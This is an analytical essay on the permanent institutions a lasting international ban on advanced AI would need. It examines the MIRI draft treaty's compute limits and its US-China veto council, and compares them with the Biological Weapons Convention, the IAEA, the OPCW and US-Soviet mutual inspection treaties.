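# The permanent institutions a lasting ban on advanced AI would need

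## What a lasting ban on advanced AI would prohibit

A capability prohibition is a ban on building artificial intelligence (AI) above some level of ability. Unlike a ban on particular uses, such as a law against face recognition in the street, it applies whatever the owner plans to do with the system. Several groups of researchers and campaigners want an international ban of this kind on artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe that developers do not know how to make ASI reliably do what people want, and that humanity might not survive a failure.

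The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a model treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The treaty (the "MIRI draft") would leave existing AI in use but halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI) until someone can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They argue that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI causes human extinction, and that no government would accept such odds from a nuclear plant. They also concede that the ban would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, exposing sensitive information to inspectors and handing governments powers that they could abuse.

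The central difficulty of a ban is that nobody can inspect for artificial superintelligence (ASI). A chemical weapons inspector can test a sample for sarin, but there is no safe test for whether an AI can "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which is how the MIRI draft defines ASI. Inspectors also cannot judge a system before it exists, because no one can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do until its developers have trained it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit ability directly but say they cannot, so they limit three proxies instead: the computation used in training, the chips that perform it, and research that would make either limit useless. Under the draft, anyone who develops AI beyond these limits without permission is legally presumed to be trying to build ASI. An inspector therefore has to establish only the size of a training run,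 not the developer's intent or the system's abilities.

### Training, inference and the units of measurement

A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, consists of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the model can predict and generate text (Scientific American, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Developers usually begin with pre-training on a very large body of data, then adapt the model to particular tasks in post-training. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. The MIRI draft's limits on computation apply to training. Owners could keep running existing models, but they would be supervised when using large sets of chips.

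A training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. For most language models, the total is roughly six times the number of weights active at each step, multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Hardware speed is measured in H100-equivalents, where one is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

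The draft's main limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, or a million billion billion operations. One H100 chip running at full speed would need about 32 years to reach it. Sixteen would need about two years under Scher and colleagues' realistic but optimistic assumptions of lower-precision arithmetic and chips that are busy half the time. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, the largest known data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At half its rated speed, it would reach the limit in under 25 minutes if one run could spread across the whole site.

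### The limits in the MIRI draft

Under the draft, new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must report it beforehand, open the code and data to review, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for inspectors' written consent. Runs below 10²² need no permission. Further training of AI systems that already exist when the treaty takes effect must stay under 10²³ FLOP. The treaty's technical staff can exempt work they judge safe, such as self-driving cars or medical tools, subject to a veto by the governing council.

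Scher and colleagues call the numbers best guesses but give a reason for each. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect AI of that size to be harmless with mid-2025 methods, and they left some room for better methods. They chose 10²² because a run of that size takes sixteen H100s about a week, so a hobbyist would not exceed that limit by accident, and because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. The 10²³ rule addresses models whose weights are already public. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. A treaty cannot recall those copies, but it might prevent anyone from improving them much, because heavy retraining takes a lot of chips.

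The draft's limit on chips follows from the same calculation. Any connected set above 16 H100-equivalents, which the draft calls a covered chip cluster, would have to be kept at a declared and monitored site. Someone who stayed just under this limit would need about two years for a single forbidden run. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a cluster of that size is roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft.

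These limits are far below current practice. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the proposed maximum. The table compares several models with that maximum. The figures for the two mid-sized open models come from the MIRI draft, and the GPT-4 figure is a low-precision estimate by Epoch AI. *No Second Run* (2026) reports that a newly formed team at SII and Xinxu AI trained the smallest model in three months. That model has about 3 billion active weights and was trained on 11.8 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of six.

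| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Compared with the 10²⁴ limit | A new run of this size under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 801-30B-A3B (2026) | 2 × 10²³ | one-fifth | legal with approval and monitoring |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 times | illegal |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 times | illegal |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 times | illegal |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 times | illegal |

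The gap is probably wider by now. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, the largest training runs of late 2026 would use a few times 10²⁷ FLOP, thousands of times MIRI's limit. This is an extrapolation, and developers often don't disclose the real figures. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit, but developers who cross it face extra duties rather than a ban.

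### How good a stand-in is computation?

Training computation is a useful proxy for an AI model's capabilities. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) points to the link between training computation and scores on standard tests, and an outsider can estimate computation from the chips, time and electricity used. But the link with test scores is loose and changes over time.

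The main cause of the shift is algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that would take the cheat with sixteen chips two years to train today would take about 80 days with the methods of two years from now, and about nine days with those of four years from now. Individual inventions can bring faster gains than the average. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven on its own. *No Second Run* gives a small example. The team stopped two trial runs early, fixed faults in the data and the training recipe, and started again. An inspector counting tokens would have seen no difference between the three runs at one trillion tokens, but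 the average score on 22 tests was 47.8 in the first trial, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the final run.

Post-training and inference also weaken the link between training computation and ability. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, counting only the final training run and not the experiments leading up to it. Models can also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer, which a limit on training does not restrict. A new approach to AI that needed few chips would escape the limits altogether. For these reasons, the MIRI draft restricts research as well as hardware, although it describes such restrictions as "normally a bad idea".

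One premise of the draft has weakened since its publication in November 2025. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must come before anyone has trained a dangerous system, or one that can do a substantial part of AI development, because afterwards governments would also have to control inference, which would take more invasive measures. A year later, *No Second Run* described AI agents tracing faults in a training run, building parts of the data pipeline and generating training data at a small laboratory, with people still directing the work. That is well short of full automation. Still, a treaty signed now would leave in use models that are much more capable than those its drafters had in mind, and its limits on new training would not apply to them.

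### A pause with an end date and a ban without one

The prohibition in the MIRI draft has no end date. It is meant to last, roughly, until researchers have a proven record of making advanced AI safe and governments have the means to control it. Scher and colleagues accept that a shorter halt of, say, five years might reduce the risk substantially. They want a longer one because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, and because they expect governments to need years for other problems too, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Leaders who later decided that a shorter halt was enough could still end the prohibition early.

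Whether a ban has an end date largely decides what institutions it needs. Negotiators of a five-year pause could guess how far methods will improve, set the limit low enough to allow for it, and leave most of the monitoring to their intelligence services. Nobody can make that guess for thirty years, so someone has to keep lowering the limits as methods improve, using evidence that rival governments accept. Chips wear out, change hands and get faster, so a list of them is soon out of date. The officials who negotiated the treaty will retire, and governments that never shared their fears will inherit it. If the ban is to end when the world meets some condition, a body must have the authority to decide that the condition has been met, and enough standing for others to believe it. A ban without an end date therefore needs permanent organisations with staff, budgets and legal powers.

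### Who wants what in late 2026

No state is known to have adopted a capability prohibition on AI as of early December 2026. Support for one comes mostly from outside government. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence. The ban would be lifted only once most scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now rather than wait for another warning shot.

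People inside the industry have asked for milder measures than a ban. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause, but Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, still called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

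Governments are divided as well. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, describes the UN General Assembly's opening week in September. Twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Of these positions, Trump's matters most for the MIRI draft, because it starts from a deal between the United States and China.

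### Three precedents

No such ban is in force anywhere, so evidence on how its institutions might behave has to come from older treaties against dangerous technologies. Three are especially useful because they cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and differ widely in how much checking they allow.

| | In force since | Members | What the rules forbid | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 1957 | about 180 states | The agency checks the promise, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, by states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them | The agency's own inspectors |
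| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | 1997, with the Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 states | Making, holding or using chemical weapons; owners must destroy existing stocks | The organisation's own inspectors |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | 1975 | nearly 190 states | Developing, making or holding biological and toxin weapons | No inspectorate; members consult one another and may complain to the UN Security Council |

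The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, so a time-limited agreement can become permanent. The IAEA now monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities under the treaty. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 former weapons plants, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. Scher and colleagues conclude that such precedents show that states can agree to measures like these and carry them out, but not that the same measures would work for AI.

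The proposed ban on advanced AI also has a stricter standard of success than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea built them after joining and then leaving. Most observers still credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down. The AI ban is meant to prevent even one breakout to ASI, by anyone anywhere, and by that standard the nuclear record would count as a failure.

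## A ban without inspectors: the Biological Weapons Convention

Inspectors would be among the most intrusive parts of a ban on advanced AI, so it makes sense to ask first whether a ban needs them. The closest test is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Its members outlawed biological weapons in 1975 but have never agreed on a body to check that the weapons are gone. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three original sponsors, later secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Most other members, as far as anyone can tell, have complied with the treaty.

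### What the treaty forbids and who checks

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, nor any weapon or equipment designed to spread them. Whether the work is legal therefore depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but may not grow an identical culture to make a weapon.

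The negotiators left out inspection partly because they doubted it would work. Britain, which first proposed the treaty, said in the late 1960s that verification was not technically possible. The United States had less reason than usual to insist on inspection, because President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969 and his advisers thought the weapons had little military use.

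A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the investigation. The treaty's members have held a formal consultative meeting only twice. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, and in 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories. Neither meeting settled the dispute. Russia then took its accusation to the Security Council, the first such complaint under the treaty, and only China voted with it.

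In 1986 members also agreed to exchange annual declarations. These first covered four areas and, after revisions, now include high-security laboratories, defence research, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. The highest participation so far is 113 of 189 members, or 60%, according to a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025). No more than half had taken part in any year before 2021. *BWC confidence-building measures* explains that the declarations are not legally binding and that governments still disagree about whether they have to submit them. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, notes that 74 of the 113 states let only other members read their declarations. The public can therefore read declarations from 39 countries, about a fifth of the membership. No official body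 has the job of comparing the declarations with one another or checking whether they are accurate.

The treaty's only permanent staff are the support unit, which members created in 2006 and enlarged from three people to four in 2022. It organises meetings, collects the declarations and helps governments fill them in. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the convention's annual budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, calls the arrangement "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

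### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, but it expanded the programme most after signing the treaty in 1972. Within two years the government had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed more than 30,000 people and that about as many worked elsewhere in the programme. By his account, the country stockpiled hundreds of tonnes of anthrax and dozens of tonnes of plague and smallpox, and a plant he had run in Kazakhstan could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a single wartime production cycle. Historians dispute some of his figures, but they don't dispute that the programme was enormous.

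The outside world had one good chance to notice the Soviet program. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and repeated this when the United States asked for an explanation in 1980. The treaty offered no useful next step, because the Soviet Union could veto any investigation by the Security Council. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the official story plausible. Meselson was able to take a small team to the city in 1992, thirteen years after the leak, because the Soviet Union had collapsed. The team settled where the anthrax came from by using interviews, a map and weather records to work out where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

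Defectors exposed the rest of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the treaty took effect, and gave the first account from a senior insider. Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed that account in much greater detail. Western intelligence services had suspected a programme but badly underestimated its size. The MIRI draft would give legal protection to people like Pasechnik and Alibek.

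The visits that followed are some of the best evidence on what inspectors can do. In January 1991 American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites under a private arrangement with the Soviet government. Their hosts stalled, cleaned up and denied everything. But the visitors knew from Pasechnik what to look for, and saw equipment that made no sense for vaccine work, including a chamber for explosive tests. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Russia then agreed to further visits but never opened its military laboratories, and the visits ended in the mid-1990s. The US government still believes that Russia has an offensive programme.

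Soviet experts made a return visit to the United States in December 1991. Alibek, who went with them, had assumed for years that the Americans were cheating too, as had many of his colleagues. He wrote that seeing the abandoned American facilities convinced him otherwise. Mutual suspicion had been one of the justifications for the Soviet programme, and for almost twenty years neither side had a way to dispel it under the treaty.

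### Why members never added verification

News of the Soviet programme, and fear of Iraq's, led members to reconsider in 1991. They asked a group of government experts to study possible measures, from satellite images to visits and sampling. The experts reported in 1993 that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could help. The BWC Special Conference (1994) found the study a good basis for further work but recorded open technical questions about which agents to cover and in what quantities.

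Members spent the next six years negotiating a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. It would have set up an organisation in The Hague, made declarations compulsory, and provided for visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. Progress was slow, and in 1997 negotiators had still not agreed that there would be an organisation. A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) required each state to send a declaration "[to the future Organization]" within "[60] days", with square brackets around words that some government had not accepted.

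In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol. It gave three main reasons:

- Biological equipment and materials are dual-use, meaning that they serve civilian and military purposes equally well, so an inspector who found a fermenter and a culture of anthrax would have learned little about their owner's intentions.
- Visits could expose the trade secrets of drug and biotechnology companies, as well as American research into defences against germ weapons.
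- Cheats would hide their work in places they did not declare, or clean up before the inspectors arrived, so the protocol would burden honest states without catching dishonest ones.

Supporters of the protocol conceded that they did not expect visits to prove a country innocent. They wanted to stop governments from using large civilian plants as cover, and to have an agreed way of asking questions when something looked wrong. Several other governments also had doubts about the text, but only the United States refused it outright. Because the group worked by consensus, its refusal was enough to end the talks.

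For two decades members held meetings and agreed on little. In 2021 the United States proposed a new working group, and the 2022 review conference created one. Its mandate covers seven topics, including verification and "possible legally-binding measures", and it too works by consensus. By the end of August 2026 it had spent more than fifty days on substantive discussions. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the monitoring service CBW Events, says that delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of a final report but were still arguing about the rest. Iran and Russia had raised the most objections. The United States had questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. Members also disagreed about trade. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some states want easier access to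 biological materials and know-how, while others insist on their right to refuse exports.

Even if members adopt the report, it will not create an inspectorate. The draft proposes another group, open to all members, to discuss verification. In August delegates agreed on what that group may discuss. One topic, according to a United Nations transcript of the session, is agents and toxins, "including quantities". The 1994 conference had left almost the same question open.

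The working group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week so that the 2027 review conference could act on the report, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

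### Trump's AI verification system

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This looked like a reversal of American policy since 2001. A month later the United States (2025) repeated the offer in a UN committee and urged other countries to help it develop tools for "enforcement, verification and implementation".

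Little has followed in public. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, reports that Trump gave the subject less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that his government published no plan. When the working group met that December, the American delegation submitted no paper on the idea. It held a lunchtime event where Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, suggested using AI to help governments complete their declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in the last paragraph of his remarks but did not connect it to AI.

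However good its software, the proposed AI system would also be limited by its data, because BWC members have not agreed to supply much information. Georgetown Security Studies Review points out that a system trained on public declarations would cover only the minority of states that publish them, and would tend to flag the most open countries because they offer the most data. It could still help find gaps and contradictions, which analysts could raise through the treaty's consultations. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) calls ideas for using AI to detect weapons programmes or support verification "largely untested" and adds that some are politically contentious.

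### Did the lack of inspectors matter?

This history suggests that a ban without inspectors invites cheating. The Soviet government expanded its programme just as it joined the treaty and hid it for well over a decade. It could explain away the mass poisoning at Sverdlovsk because nobody had the right to go and look. An organisation with that right could have got there while the evidence was fresh.

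On the other reading, which is more favourable to the treaty, the BWC made germ weapons shameful, and that was enough to deter most governments. CBW Events calls the BWC an "underlying success" because biological weapons did not spread over the past half-century the way many commentators had feared. Inspectors might even have done harm. If they had toured Biopreparat's vaccine plants in 1985 and found vaccines, the Soviet Union could have pointed to a clean report, and Western governments might have paid less attention to Pasechnik four years later.

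Iraq offers a partial test of the worry about false assurance. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors there had wider powers than any treaty body has ever had, yet it took them until 1995 to get Iraq to admit producing biological weapons agents. The crucial evidence came from purchase records, which showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Even then, the government admitted to filling weapons only after the official who had run its arms programmes defected to Jordan. So inspectors may well miss a biological programme if they only visit sites, but they have a much better chance of finding it if they can also trace supplies and follow up tips. The protocol of 2001 would have given inspectors only some of those powers. It would probably have made the Soviet programme riskier and more expensive without preventing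 it.

The success of the norm is harder to assess, because nobody can count undiscovered programmes and the declarations are too patchy to help. The treaty may also get credit for restraint that had other causes. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. If so, many governments had little desire for the weapons they gave up.

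### Which of the obstacles apply to AI?

That last point is the main reason not to expect a bare promise to work for AI. Advanced AI is very profitable and has obvious military uses, and developers gain from each step towards the banned technology. Supporters of a ban would answer that superintelligence is like a plague that always infects the attacker, so no government that understood the danger would want to build it. That may be right, but the danger would deter only governments that believed in it. Lewis, writing about agreements on AI, lists a shared perception of the threat as the first requirement, and he thinks China's leaders expect to manage the risks without a pause.

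The dual-use problem is milder for AI in one respect. Chips are as dual-use as fermenters, but under the MIRI draft inspectors would usually judge a training run by its size rather than its purpose. The problem remains for the exemptions for safe uses such as medical tools. It is worse for the controls on research, because the same software improvement might both cut a hospital's computing bill and help a violator stay under the limit.

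Secrecy would be at least as great an obstacle as it was in 2001. The weights of a leading model are worth far more than most drug recipes, and a thief can copy them onto a few drives. A ban would reduce the commercial value of some secrets, since nobody could lawfully use the methods for training larger models while it lasted. But those secrets would still be valuable to militaries and to any company that expected the ban to end.

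Dangerous AI work is currently harder to hide than biological weapons work. According to Lewis, earlier negotiators considered restrictions on breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons. A data centre with a million chips is easy to recognise, and its demand for electricity is hard to conceal. Like Iraq's bacterial nutrients, chips come from a few suppliers and can be accounted for. But this advantage shrinks as AI methods improve. If sixteen chips, or later four, were enough for a dangerous run, inspectors would be looking for something the size of a laboratory bench, and the American objections of 2001 would apply almost unchanged.

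A ban on superintelligence also leaves less time to discover a violation. The Soviet stockpile did no harm outside the country while it went undetected, because no one used it, and a later government could order its destruction. Supporters of an AI ban do not expect to be able to undo a violation that produces superintelligence. The West waited fourteen years for Pasechnik to defect. A violator with sixteen chips would reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about two years, and one with a hidden data centre would reach it much sooner.

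The BWC shows the risk of signing a treaty first and adding inspectors later. Its members have been trying to add them since 1991, under a rule that lets any one of 189 governments block a decision. The IAEA did gain stronger powers decades after its founding, but it had inspectors from the start, and its members were improving a system that already worked. Drafters who think an AI ban will need inspectors therefore have good reason to include them in the original treaty, along with a decision-making rule that gives no single member a veto.

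## Who decides: the council and its technical staff

Any of the 189 governments in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) can block a decision. The MIRI draft would give that power only to the United States and China, which should make decisions quicker. But other governments have most reason to watch these two, since their companies lead the field, and either could veto an inspection on its own territory.

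### The executive council and the technical secretariat

Article III of the draft creates two bodies. The executive council makes the political decisions. It sets policy and the budget, appoints the head of the technical staff, decides whether a member country has broken the treaty, and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites where someone suspects a violation. The United States and China are its first members. It acts by consensus, so a proposal fails if either objects. The technical secretariat, which the draft calls the Coalition Technical Body, does the daily work. Its divisions would track chips, check how owners use them, police research and combine intelligence reports from member countries. Either council member can veto any of the secretariat's decisions.

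The draft has no assembly where all members vote. The council can invite other countries to join its discussions and see sensitive information. It can also admit new members, and Scher and colleagues have in mind states with significant power or with specific leverage over AI development. They kept the council small because a treaty is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to agree, and every new council member would have a veto.

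A Director-General runs the secretariat for a four-year term, renewable once, as at the OPCW. Both council members must agree on the appointment, so neither has to accept someone it regards as hostile, but they might fail to agree on anyone. The World Trade Organization fills its appeals court by consensus, and from 2017 the United States refused to approve new judges. By December 2019 the court had too few judges left to hear a case.

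The Director-General's main independent power is to change technical limits immediately when waiting would create a security risk. This power covers the training limits, the size at which a chip cluster needs monitoring, and the boundaries of banned research. A change lapses after thirty days unless both council members approve it. Suppose someone published a method that cut the computation needed for training by a factor of seven, as the transformer did. The Director-General could lower the main training limit from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.4 × 10²³ the same day. If China thought the change would mainly hurt Chinese companies, it could withhold its approval, and the old limit would return after the thirty days.

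The consensus rule makes it harder to deliberately relax the treaty's limits under short-term pressure, as Scher and colleagues argue, but a limit on computation also loosens without a vote as methods improve. If methods kept improving threefold a year and the council could not agree on a new limit for five years, developers could legally build models that would take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods, roughly half of what xAI used for Grok 4. The draft's research controls should slow this loosening, though probably not stop it. A long ban would need to tighten limits more often than relax them, yet the rule makes both equally hard. Drafters could fix this by letting an emergency reduction stand until both council members vote to lift it.

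Under Article XIV, an amendment to the treaty takes effect once the council agrees on it by consensus, so the United States and China could change all other members' obligations without their consent. The council sends each proposed amendment to all members with an explanation. Other members can suggest amendments, but the council may ignore them. Every three years the council must invite all members to a conference to review how the treaty is working, but the conference cannot change the text.

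### How the nuclear and chemical weapons bodies vote

Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW gives any government a veto on its council. The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. The outgoing board designates 13 of them, mostly states with advanced nuclear technology, and the general conference of all members elects the rest. Under the IAEA statute, each board member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, although the budget needs two thirds. Governors usually settle matters without a vote. When they can't, a majority can overrule a great power. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China both voted against the finding, which China could have blocked alone under the MIRI draft's rule.

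The full membership elects the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council by region for two-year terms. Substantive decisions need two thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In July 2020 the council condemned Syria for using chemical weapons with 29 votes, over the opposition of Russia, China and Iran. No state has a permanent seat, and Russia lost its seat in the 2023 elections for the first time since the organisation began. It did not leave the convention in response.

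### Stopping an inspection and starting one

The difference between these voting rules matters most for challenge inspections. Suppose American satellites detect a large, unexplained source of heat at a Chinese military base, and the United States suspects a hidden data centre.

If the ban followed the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and the United States wanted a site in China inspected, it would send its request to the council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General would check that the request was complete and give China at least 12 hours' warning before inspectors reached the border. The council would have 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection, and could do so only if it found the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. Stopping it would take the votes of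 three quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the United States nor China could vote. If both had seats, 31 of the other 39 members would have to vote against the inspection, so it would go ahead if nine of them abstained.

China could not refuse the visit. It could protect equipment and data unrelated to the treaty, but would have to give inspectors enough access to settle the question. All members would then receive the inspectors' report. The council would consider whether China had broken the rules and whether the United States had abused its right to request an inspection, and it could make the United States pay part of the cost. No member is known to have requested such an inspection, so these rules remain untested.

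Under the MIRI draft, the United States would put its request to a council on which China has one of the two votes. Nothing in the text stops a member from voting on an inspection of itself, so China could block the inspection by objecting. If it agreed, it would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile watch the base and search vehicles leaving it. China would also have a say over who was on the inspection team. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention requires a large majority to stop an inspection, while the draft requires unanimity to start one.

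The veto would also protect friends of the two powers. China could block an inspection in Pakistan, and the United States could block one in Israel. Even a formal finding that China had broken the treaty would need China's vote. Drafters could not solve this simply by copying the convention's ban on interested parties voting, because a dispute between the only two council members would leave nobody to vote.

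Defenders of this arrangement would probably argue that the two governments would not join without it. The United States and the Soviet Union made a Security Council veto a condition of joining the United Nations. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial counterexample, because the United States, Russia and China all accepted its rule that nobody can refuse a challenge inspection. However, the American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, which in effect gives the United States a veto.

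Defenders could add that neither power would depend on the council for information. Each would keep using its own satellites, signal intercepts and other remote intelligence, which treaties call national technical means, and members would promise not to hide activities from this monitoring. The secretariat would have to give both governments everything it collected, unfiltered. If one power blocked an inspection and the evidence against it were credible, the other could respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, sabotage or attack the site without asking the council first.

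This defence is reasonable for large data centres, which intelligence services can probably find, but weaker for small or well-guarded sites. Scher and colleagues accept that gathering intelligence may not be feasible inside a rival's military facilities, where an inspection would be most useful. The veto could also harm an honest government. If China refused access to the base to protect a secret radar, the United States could not tell whether China was hiding a data centre, and would have to ignore its suspicion or act on thin evidence. A similar veto helped leave questions about the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak unresolved until the Soviet Union collapsed.

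### Letting rivals inspect each other

Rivals can also agree to inspect each other without any council. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each could visit the other's listed sites at short notice up to 20 times a year at first, a limit that later fell to 10. The host had no say in whether a visit took place.

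Each side also kept permanent monitors outside one of the other's missile factories. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a plant in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans chose Votkinsk because it made the SS-25, a legal long-range missile with a stage that looked much like part of the banned SS-20. Satellites could not reliably tell the two apart, but inspectors at the gate could measure what came out.

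New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia and gave each country up to 18 inspections a year. They carried out 328 before the pandemic interrupted visits in March 2020.

Neither treaty is still in force. The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, although the treaty itself had no end date. When the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile in 2014, it had no right to inspect. It withdrew in 2019, and Russia dropped its remaining restraint in 2025. New START's inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused them in August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and suspended its participation the following February. The treaty expired in February 2026, the latest date its text allowed. Inspections between rivals can be very thorough, but a dispute about something else can end them.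 An international secretariat at least has other members with a reason to keep it running.

Mutual inspection has been most common in treaties between two countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the two sides did the inspecting themselves in 95% of cases. In treaties with more members, an international organisation supplied the inspectors in 47% of cases. They suggest this is partly because two countries can easily arrange visits to each other, but hundreds of such arrangements are difficult to coordinate. They also think accused governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. Their figures don't measure which inspectors detected more cheating.

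The MIRI draft combines the two models. An international secretariat would handle declarations and set standards, but the United States and China would run their own verification and provide many of the inspectors. The draft omits the INF treaty feature that would be most useful here, the right to make a set number of visits without the other side's permission. It already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any country. If some of those 20 needed no vote, neither power could block every inspection of itself, and each would still know the maximum it might have to accept. That would go further than the INF treaty, whose short-notice visits covered only listed sites, so both militaries would probably resist it.

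### States without a seat

The draft would require other countries to declare their chips, restrict their researchers and admit inspectors, but would give them little control. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. The secretariat would also share information about the run with both governments. A Brazilian or French company might reasonably worry that the governments of its main competitors would learn its methods.

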